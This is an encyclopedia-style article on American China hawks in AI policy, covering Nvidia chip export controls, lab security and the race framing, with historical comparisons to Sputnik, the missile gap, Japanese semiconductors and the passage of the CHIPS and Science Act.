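# National-security hawks and the race with China in American AI politics

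## Who the national-security hawks are and what they want from AI policy

National-security hawks, or China hawks, are American policymakers and advisers of either party who judge AI policy first by its effect on US power relative to China. When they assess a chip sale, a safety rule or a research budget, they consider that effect before profits, jobs and the risk of accidents. This priority rests on the China-race frame, the description of AI development as a contest that one of the two countries will win.

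Hausenloy (2025), an independent AI policy researcher, traces the group in part to Donald Trump's first administration. In 2019 Trump signed the first executive order on AI, which tied American leadership in the technology to economic and national security. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, took the same view, as did Mike Waltz, the first national security adviser of Trump's second term.

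Congress was alarmed about China before it took much interest in AI. House Republicans formed a China Task Force in May 2020, partly because of accusations that Beijing had covered up the outbreak of COVID-19. *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz, 2024) recounts that the technology section of the task force's report that September dealt mainly with Chinese 5G equipment and gave AI less attention. Kuntz judges that by 2024 almost all American policymakers ranked losing to China above any other risk from AI, though they rarely explained in detail what they feared China would do with it.

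### Why "faction" is the right word

The hawks have no leader, membership or agreed platform. The think tank FPRI (2025) mapped the schools of thought on China around Trump and warned that they "are not organized coalitions or factions", since many thinkers fall between schools and Republican politicians move from one to another as the situation demands.

Justen raises a different objection in *A guide to the AI tribes*, which is that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", so the phrase doesn't distinguish one group from another. Safety advocates, who mainly worry that advanced AI could cause catastrophe through accident, misuse or loss of control, have argued that regulation helps to beat China by building trust in AI. Investors and OpenAI have argued that light regulation will beat China. People who share the goal also disagree about whether to pursue it by withholding chips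 from China or selling them to it.

Justen is right about the slogan. A better sign of a hawk is a willingness to apply the test when it is inconvenient. In 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, resume sales of one model to China. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that security experts and officials from Trump's own first term wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling the decision "a strategic misstep". They had little to gain within their party from objecting. Senate Democrats also pressed Trump over his dealings with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), but senators risk much less when they criticise a president of the other party, so their criticism reveals less about their convictions.

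### Denying China advanced chips

The hawks want to deny China advanced chips, prevent theft from American AI labs, and develop AI faster than China does. Safety advocates usually support the chip controls and lab security but often resist the push for speed.

Chips matter because of the kind of arithmetic AI requires. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, which takes vast numbers of multiplications that can mostly run at the same time. An ordinary processor handles a few tasks at a time, while an AI chip performs thousands of simple calculations at once. The AI chip also has very fast memory beside it, which matters most when the finished model is answering users. The chips' processing power is called compute, and a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers.

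China cannot yet make many advanced AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that Chinese output would reach only 1 to 2 percent of US production in 2026. Export controls, which forbid or require a licence for sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, can therefore hold back Chinese AI in a way that rules about published research could not.

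Most of the argument is about a few Nvidia chips. The H20 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation. The newer Blackwell generation includes the flagship B300 and the B30A, a version for the Chinese market.

| Chip | Generation | Processing power | Sales to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, reduced to meet earlier export rules | Baseline | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
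| H200 | Hopper | Over 6 times the H20 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| B30A | Blackwell | Over 12 times the H20 | Presumption of denial |
| B300 | Blackwell | Higher still, with two processor dies to the B30A's one | Presumption of denial |

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the multiple for the H200, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* gives the one for the B30A. Comparing individual chips can mislead, because buyers link thousands of them into clusters and can make up for weaker chips by buying more. IFP calculated that a Chinese lab using H200s could match an American training cluster of B300s for about 50 percent more money. Hawks therefore object to selling any of the newest chips, and also to selling older ones in large numbers.

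The same analysts estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to less than seven times as much. The ratios depend on guesses about Chinese subsidies, demand and the number formats that developers use, but sales would shrink the American advantage regardless, because China's factories fall so far short of demand that most imported chips would add to its supply.

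Safety advocates have their own reason to like the policy, since it limits how many developers can build the most dangerous systems. Jason Matheny's career combined the two concerns. He researched threats to human survival at Oxford before working on AI and national security in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, names him among the people behind the chip controls of October 2022.

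### Protecting the labs

A trained model consists of numbers called weights. Producing them takes enormous amounts of compute, but anyone with access to the files can copy them and run the model. By stealing the weights, China could gain much of what the chip controls are meant to keep from it.

Hausenloy lists measures that hawks who hold this view might adopt: keeping weights and training methods secret, making it a crime to pass restricted AI information to Chinese entities, and classifying some techniques as defense technology. The same reasoning is also a reason to oppose open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hausenloy argues that open release especially helps China, because China has strong engineers but less compute.

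Safety advocates can also reach the hawks' conclusion here, for a different reason. A thief who has a model's weights can retrain it to help with a biological weapon, even if the developer trained it to refuse, and the developer can't monitor how people use the stolen copy or switch it off. Security against Chinese spies also protects the weights from criminal groups.

### Developing AI faster than China

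Hawks want faster permits for data centres, more military use of AI and fewer rules that slow American developers. The most ambitious proposal is a government-led "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

Safety advocates disagree with the hawks here because many of the rules the advocates want take time to obey. In 2024 they supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer, a campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm has money at stake and is hardly a typical hawk, but its argument persuades only people who already accept the hawks' test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how a choice among reasonable policies becomes a question of national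 survival once officials equate leadership in AI with national security.

The two groups disagree even more sharply about a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable models. Hawks think a pause would give China time to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues instead that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence.

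The conflict is only partial, because hawks differ over how much they fear AI itself. Hausenloy divides them into those who would "Accelerate America" and those who would "Obstruct China", and suggests that officials lean towards obstruction as they grow more afraid of losing control of advanced AI. In the most extreme version of this position, the United States would restrain its own work on superintelligence in return for an agreement with China that inspectors could verify. Hausenloy favours such a deal but names few officials who do, so it is better read as a position hawks could hold than as one many of them do.

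### The other camps

Four other camps take part in these disputes:

- Safety advocates include researchers who have warned about AI for decades and, since 2023, eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
- Chip sellers and others who favour exports, among them Nvidia and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, argue that America wins when the world runs on American hardware and software.
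- Opponents of regulation, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, believe that rules written for hypothetical dangers will hold back a technology of great benefit.
- Populists such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley distrust large technology firms and, as The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes, fear for workers, children and local communities.

These camps overlap, and their alliances change with the subject. Sacks, for instance, favours both chip exports and light regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, a defeat for the technology industry. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* connects the defeat to a split between Trump's populist supporters and his Silicon Valley allies. A critic of the industry quoted in The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight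 in Washington’* counted the national-security camp as an ally of the populists and of conservative family groups.

### Where the hawks work, and how a chip sale gets approved

Much of the faction's analysis comes from a few think tanks. Transformer singles out the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, RAND, and the Special Competitive Studies Project associated with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. CSET and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is concerned with global catastrophic risks and funds much AI safety work. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

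Within the government, the Pentagon has an interest in AI policy because it buys AI and would have to face a better-armed China. Its request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more direct power over chips because it writes and enforces US export controls.

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults other departments, including the Pentagon, before approving or refusing. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Officials are expected to refuse under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant can overcome it, while under "case-by-case" review they weigh each application on its facts.

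In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The applicant must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

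The rule took effect on the day of publication, because the law exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual period of public comment. An administration can therefore loosen or tighten controls quickly. The Commerce Department tightened them in November 2026, when it moved against smuggling and China's use of overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Hawks try to steer BIS but do not always control it. In the bureau's announcement of the H200 decision, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision with the exporters' argument that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

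Hawks in Congress want limits that a president cannot lift by changing a regulation. The House China committee, set up in January 2023, lets them investigate and publicise what they find. The intelligence committees follow Chinese espionage. Bills on export controls mostly go through the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairmen can do a lot to advance or block them.

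The armed services committees control the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill through which such bills most often become law. Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century, whereas a separate chip bill may never reach a vote. To defeat one attached measure, a legislator has to oppose the whole defense bill, and a president has to veto it. The Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its main powers, passed as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

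The House and Senate each prepare a version of the annual defense authorization bill, the NDAA, and negotiators then settle a common text. Attaching a measure usually requires the consent of the committees responsible for its subject. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict chip exports, into the Senate version for fiscal year 2027. It still needed the approval of the Senate Banking chairman, Tim Scott, who agreed on December 3 to include three chip bills. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package required, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

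Other camps also use the NDAA to pursue their AI policy goals. In November 2025, opponents of regulation tried to add preemption, a federal override of state AI laws, to that year's bill. As Justen recounts, more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it, and the attempt failed.

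## Sputnik, the missile gap and the fear of Japanese chips, 1957 to 1991

Hawks judge technology policy by its effect on a rival, a practice older than AI. Between 1957 and 1991, many American officials feared losing to the Soviet Union in satellites and missiles, and then to Japan in computer chips. People on both sides of the argument about China now cite these episodes.

### Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was a harmless 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter. Most of the fear was about the rocket, because a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit might also deliver a nuclear warhead to the United States. Some politicians also feared Soviet control of space. *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024) recounts that Senator Lyndon Johnson told his fellow Democrats that the winners of the space race would have "total control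 over the earth".

The evidence for a Soviet lead in rocketry was good. In August the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in November it launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,121 pounds. But Soviet engineers needed such powerful rockets partly because they had not learned to make light equipment. Their warheads were still too big for the missile's nose cone, and they couldn't be sure of landing one near its target. The US Army had tested a rocket in September 1956 that flew high enough to launch a satellite, but President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had assigned the satellite to a separate programme to avoid disrupting work on missiles.

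Historians disagree about how much the public panicked. Yanek Mieczkowski thinks politicians and journalists generated most of the alarm, and a survey by Claude Robinson supports him. Robinson found that 40 percent of Americans had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought, while 80 percent believed their country was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. But some of his data came from after the first American satellite launch, which may have calmed people.

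Wilkinson argues in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that secrecy made the fear worse. Later in October, the magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile launches for two years. Its readers learned that the Soviet programme was advanced and that their own government had known. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that American prestige abroad had suffered severely and that allies were worried about the military balance.

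The government responded with two new agencies and an education law. The defense secretary set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) on February 7, 1958. It first worked on space technology, missile defense and solid rocket fuel, according to DARPA's *ARPA Is Born*. Eisenhower wanted to leave space to the military, but his science advisers persuaded him to accept a civilian agency, and in July he signed the law creating NASA.

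The National Defense Education Act followed in September. It offered fellowships and loans to students and gave states money for teaching science, mathematics and modern languages. Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* describes it as the first major federal move into school curricula since 1917. Eisenhower's original proposal would have cost $1.6 billion over four years. Sputnik made the bill easier to pass, but Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible for education, later recalled that the administration had decided to emphasise science teaching before the satellite flew.

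The Soviet lead was brief. James Killian, the president's science adviser, told Eisenhower in December 1957 that American missile progress was "impressive" and that the country trailed mainly because it had started later. The first American satellite reached orbit on February 1, 1958, and the United States had launched 31 by the end of 1960.

### The missile gap

American nuclear strategy depended on the bombers of Strategic Air Command. If the Soviet Union built enough ICBMs, it might destroy those bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

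Eisenhower had asked a panel under H. Rowan Gaither to assess a $40 billion plan for shelters against nuclear attack, but the panel went well beyond its instructions. In its report of November 7, 1957, it warned that Strategic Air Command might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and its most urgent proposals would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years.

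Part of the panel's case was economic. The extract in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) puts Soviet output at more than a third of American output and growing 50 percent faster. The historian David Snead points out that the panel didn't evaluate how likely Soviet leaders were to risk an attack. The panel's findings leaked to the *Washington Post* within weeks.

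The CIA, the State Department and the armed services forecast Soviet missile numbers in National Intelligence Estimates, which set out their common judgement and recorded their dissents. In November 1957 they forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash programme. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents, includes a comparison of the February 1960 forecasts with the numbers that analysts later established.

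| Date | Main forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier forecast of Soviet bombers. In 1955 American observers counted 28 long-range bombers at a Moscow air display. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and calculated how fast the factory could build more. They also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy American bases and cities, which would take about 500 bombers. CIA analysts then noticed from the tail numbers that the factory was building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. This discredited the bomber forecast, but after Sputnik the Air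 Force applied the same number to missiles.

Analysts also confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it would build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* calls this an "apples and oranges" comparison between the most missiles the Soviet Union might deploy and the number the United States planned to deploy. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, announced that the newest estimate covered what the Soviet Union would probably do. Johnson and other senators demanded to know why the measure had changed. The new forecasts were still far too high because analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy its first ICBM widely. That missile was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

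The strongest evidence against the missile gap was that analysts could find no sign of a large Soviet missile force. By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find traces of work on that scale. But U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that May, and the flights over its territory ended.

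John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In a speech to the American Legion Convention, he warned of a period when the Soviet Union would be "outproducing us two or three to one" in missiles, and cited the Gaither report (Kennedy 1960). That year, 47 percent of Americans believed the Soviets were ahead in producing missiles and rockets (Burkee 2004).

Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Kennedy received a detailed intelligence briefing during the campaign that covered the missile gap. The briefing would not have settled the question, because the August 1960 estimate still included a CIA forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 and an Air Force forecast of 700. Kennedy can fairly be accused of preferring the more alarming forecasts, but they came from the intelligence agencies.

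Eisenhower had already added about $2 billion to the defense budget under pressure from Sputnik, the Gaither report and the Democrats. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two further increases that together raised the budget by more than 15 percent. Preble argues in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) that the Kennedy administration perpetuated the myth of a missile gap to justify its military build-up.

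In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), the September estimate that settled the matter, put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, although the Air Force still estimated about 50. With photographs of the launch sites, the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91.

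The fear still had some basis. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of American allies in Europe. Penkovskiy also warned that the ICBMs would come eventually, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more of them than the United States.

Several groups gained from the mistake. The Air Force used it to argue for more bombers and missiles, and the Democrats used it against Eisenhower, who could not answer fully without revealing the U-2. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. Khrushchev also benefited, because he wanted Americans to believe in Soviet power. But self-interest did not reliably show whose forecasts were wrong. The Army and Navy had a strong reason to make low forecasts, because they competed with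 the Air Force for money, and their forecasts came closest to the truth.

Honest analysts could also be misled if their information came from one interested party. The RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and relied on Air Force figures. Its strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles, because they didn't know that some agencies were predicting 50.

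### Japanese chips and computers

In the 1980s the rival was Japan, an American ally. American companies had dominated the early market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Japanese companies overtook them in the first half of the decade and held roughly 80 percent of the world market at their peak. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip in 1970, left the DRAM business in 1985.

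In 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that commercial losses in chips threatened national security, using reasoning that today's hawks would recognise. It said that American forces relied on superior electronics to offset larger Soviet numbers, that superior electronics required leadership in chips, and that chipmakers needed high-volume products such as memory to keep their factories competitive. The market-share figures were solid, unlike the missile forecasts, but it was a guess that a country that lost the memory-chip market would go on to lose the rest of the industry.

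Washington first turned to trade policy. Under the semiconductor agreement of 1986, Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips below cost and to open its own market. A confidential side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of chip sales in Japan within five years, up from about 10 percent. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan judged that Japan was breaking the agreement and imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese exports. The two governments openly included the 20 percent figure in a new agreement in 1991, and foreign companies reached it in late 1992.

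In 1987 fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The Pentagon subsidized it with about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members matched that amount. Sematech soon focused on strengthening the American suppliers of chip-making machines, on whom all its members depended.

Japan's work on AI caused a separate alarm. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take the lead in computing. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. DARPA promised the armed services a self-driving land vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter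 pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

Also in 1987, the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair revealed that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, had secretly sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools for shaping submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, had supplied the computer controls. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. The machine tools probably helped make Soviet submarines quieter, but the improvement had started before they arrived, partly because American traitors had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear its submarines.

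Most of the larger fears proved wrong. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with working machines that few people wanted, because ordinary processors had become fast and cheap. The Strategic Computing Initiative fell short of its goals for machine intelligence, although it funded useful research on parallel computers and self-driving vehicles. American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales by 1993. Japan's share fell from about half in the late 1980s to about a tenth by 2019.

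US policy probably hastened that decline, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Some observers, especially in Japan, do blame American pressure. The trade agreement limited how aggressively Japanese companies could price their chips, and the yen rose steeply after the Plaza Accord of 1985, a deal among five governments to lower the dollar. The price floors also helped the South Korean company Samsung enter the market and then take the lead in memory chips, though they raised Japanese profits for a time. But Japanese companies were also slow to adapt to cheap personal computers and to the separation of chip design from manufacturing. America's recovery owed most to Intel's microprocessors, not to the memory chips that had caused the alarm.

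### The comparison with AI and China

The Sputnik analogy has been applied to both China and the United States. The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China had its "Sputnik moment" when an AI program from Google's DeepMind beat the best human players of the board game Go. In January 2025 Marc Andreessen used the same phrase for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The missile gap appeals more to sceptics. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl applied it to AI. They wrote that American experts had twice raced against a rival who was barely competing, first Nazi Germany over the atomic bomb and then the Soviet Union over ICBMs. They quote the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who recalled that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four ICBMs". The estimate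 actually said 10 to 25, and the figure of four launchers comes from later analysis, but their point holds either way. They also concede that the atomic scientists were right to go ahead in 1942, given how little the scientists knew. They advise investing in better intelligence before committing to a sprint.

Other scholars object to the language of arms races. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could help start one and crowd out discussion of safety. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too low to fit the usual definition of an arms race. He still worried that competition would lead armed forces to deploy systems before testing them properly.

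Hawks can draw on the Cold War to reply that American restraint won't stop a rival that builds weapons for its own reasons. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites work from the 1970s in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed that the United States had been the leading cause of the arms race. Wohlstetter had himself spread alarm about vulnerable bombers in 1959, using RAND work that drew on the inflated estimates, but that doesn't refute his later research.

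In some respects, Americans can see far more of China's AI than they could of the Soviet missile force in 1960. Chinese companies publish research and release open-weight models, which American researchers can test. In those tests, the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, so China is a real competitor in a way that the Soviet ICBM force of 1961 was not. Large data centres are also visible in satellite photographs. Unreleased models and smuggled chips are much harder to count, and Belfield and Ruhl note that software is harder to verify than most weapons. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying abilities that don't exist.

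Forecasts are still weaker evidence than observations. Like the bomber forecasts, the Institute for Progress's low estimate of Chinese chip output depends on assumptions about factories, and an error in those assumptions could make China look too weak as easily as too strong.

Japan was an ally that depended on American military protection and American customers, so Washington could bargain with it over market shares. China is a military adversary, as the Soviet Union was, but it trades with the United States on a scale the Soviet Union never did. That trade gives chip controls their force, and it also gives American companies a reason to oppose them. The closest precedent for the controls is therefore the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, in which the United States needed its allies to refuse sales to an adversary and two companies in allied countries broke the rules for money.

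Much of the spending these fears prompted was useful. ARPA went on to fund the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and better science teaching would have been worth having even if Sputnik had never flown. Part of the missile build-up was defensible too, since missiles in submarines and hardened silos were harder to destroy in a surprise attack and so made one less tempting. But Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush also sped the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The precedents support spending on research and education even if fears of China prove exaggerated. They give much less support to deploying a dangerous technology early, because the danger remains after the fear has turned out to be wrong.

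## The road to the CHIPS and Science Act, 2015 to 2022

Congress had subsidised chip manufacturing before, through Sematech, when the feared rival was Japan. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided far more money, $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, and supporters in both parties gave competition with China as a main reason.

### China's plans and the measures against ZTE and Huawei

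In May 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in ten advanced industries, including information technology, robotics and aircraft. It called for making 70 percent of core components and materials in China by 2025. American companies feared that Chinese suppliers would replace them. Hawks worried more about how China would get the technology. Chinese companies had been buying chip firms in the United States and allied countries since 2014, and American officials accused China of stealing designs and of pressing foreign companies to share technology in exchange for access to its market.

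*Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), a guide to the Act for members of Congress, put Chinese government spending on the chip industry at about $150 billion, with another $145 billion reportedly under consideration. It described China's aim as world leadership in chip design and production by 2030. But Chinese companies had only about 15 percent of world sales, mostly of generic chips, and their factories were at least a generation behind. As with the missile gap, the danger was mostly a forecast, but this one was based on published plans and real spending.

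A second Chinese plan, issued in July 2017, called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for closer ties between civilian and military research. Hawks have cited the 2030 date ever since as evidence that China is racing. Chinese national plans are partly meant to motivate local officials, so the date is better evidence of China's ambition than of its ability.

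Meanwhile, American officials were learning how much Chinese companies depended on American chips. ZTE, a maker of telephone network equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to sending American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump then let it reopen in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

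Republican hawks such as Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio joined Democrats in trying to restore the ban through the annual defense bill. They failed, but the final law stopped federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE or its larger competitor Huawei, which American officials suspected could spy for Beijing.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department required licences for American sales to Huawei, but Huawei could still order chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A year later the department extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, a method it used again in its October 2022 chip export rules. On the day the department announced the extension, TSMC said it would build a $12 billion plant in Arizona. American companies such as Apple and Nvidia also relied on TSMC's factories, and hawks had begun to see that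 as a weakness.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The 2018 defense law also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise Congress and the president on developing AI for national security. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The other 13 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Jason Matheny, who later helped bring about the chip controls. The commission unanimously approved its final report and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

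The commissioners warned that American technological dominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, they called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In NSCAI's *The Final Report*, they also urged the Pentagon to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025, and the White House to set up a new body to plan the technology competition with China.

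The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chip technology. American companies designed the best chips, but TSMC made them in Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. A blockade or invasion of the island could therefore end the American lead even if China's own factories never improved. The commissioners recommended a large tax credit for building chip plants in the United States. They also wanted Japan and the Netherlands to join in denying China the most advanced chip-making machines.

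The commissioners had a narrower interest in safety than safety advocates did. They devoted one chapter to testing AI systems and making them reliable, and in another they urged the government to work with allies and competitors to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons. But they wanted reliable systems largely so that the armed forces would trust and use them, and they did not propose slowing development.

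Several commissioners worked for companies that stood to profit from more government spending on AI. A panel of technologists and defense officials was likely to favor more money for technology, so their unanimity is weak evidence of wider agreement in Washington. The commissioners published draft legislation with their advice, which made it easy to adopt.

### From the Endless Frontier Act to the CHIPS and Science Act

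The Act grew out of two bills from 2020. In May, Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act. It would have given the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds university research, $100 billion over five years, mostly for work on technologies such as AI. The sponsors of the House version were Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican who later became the first chairman of the House China committee. In June, Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act, which proposed subsidies for chip plants.

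The Senate voted 96 to 4 in July 2020 to add the chip programme to the annual defense bill. The bill became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode a veto that Trump had issued for unrelated reasons. The law authorised the Commerce Department to run the subsidy programme but gave it no money. Congress took another 19 months to appropriate the funds.

In February 2021 Schumer asked the Democratic chairs of Senate committees and their Republican counterparts for other measures to compete with China. About half a dozen committees contributed to the resulting US Innovation and Competition Act, according to Axios' *Senate passes sweeping China competition bill in rare bipartisan vote* (2021). Mike Lee, a Republican opponent, complained that the bill had grown from 160 pages to more than 2,300, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Some Republicans didn't trust the NSF to protect its research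 from scientists compromised by China, and senators moved part of the agency's money elsewhere.

The Senate passed the bill on June 8, 2021, with votes from nineteen Republicans, according to *Senate Passes Massive Tech, Trade Bill Aimed At China* (Kragie, 2021). House Democrats wrote their own version, the America COMPETES Act, with provisions the Senate had left out. Adam Kinzinger was the only Republican who supported it in February 2022 (Gordon, 2022).

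Negotiators were still working on a common text on June 30, when the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to block the bill unless Democrats gave up a separate package of climate, health and tax measures. Democrats could pass that package without Republican votes. In mid-July it appeared to collapse because Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat, would not support it. Senate leaders then went ahead with a smaller bill containing the chip subsidies and much of the science legislation.

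The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act on July 27, 2022. Four hours later, Manchin announced that he and Schumer had agreed on a climate and tax package after all, according to an Associated Press history of the bill published by KION. House Republican leaders urged their members to reject the chip bill, but the House passed it the next day with 24 Republican votes. Biden signed it on August 9.

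| Vote | Result | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, June 2021, US Innovation and Competition Act | 68 to 32 | 49 | 19 |
| House, February 2022, America COMPETES Act | 222 to 210 | 221 | 1 |
| Senate, July 2022, CHIPS and Science Act | 64 to 33 | 47 | 17 |
| House, July 2022, CHIPS and Science Act | 243 to 187 | 219 | 24 |

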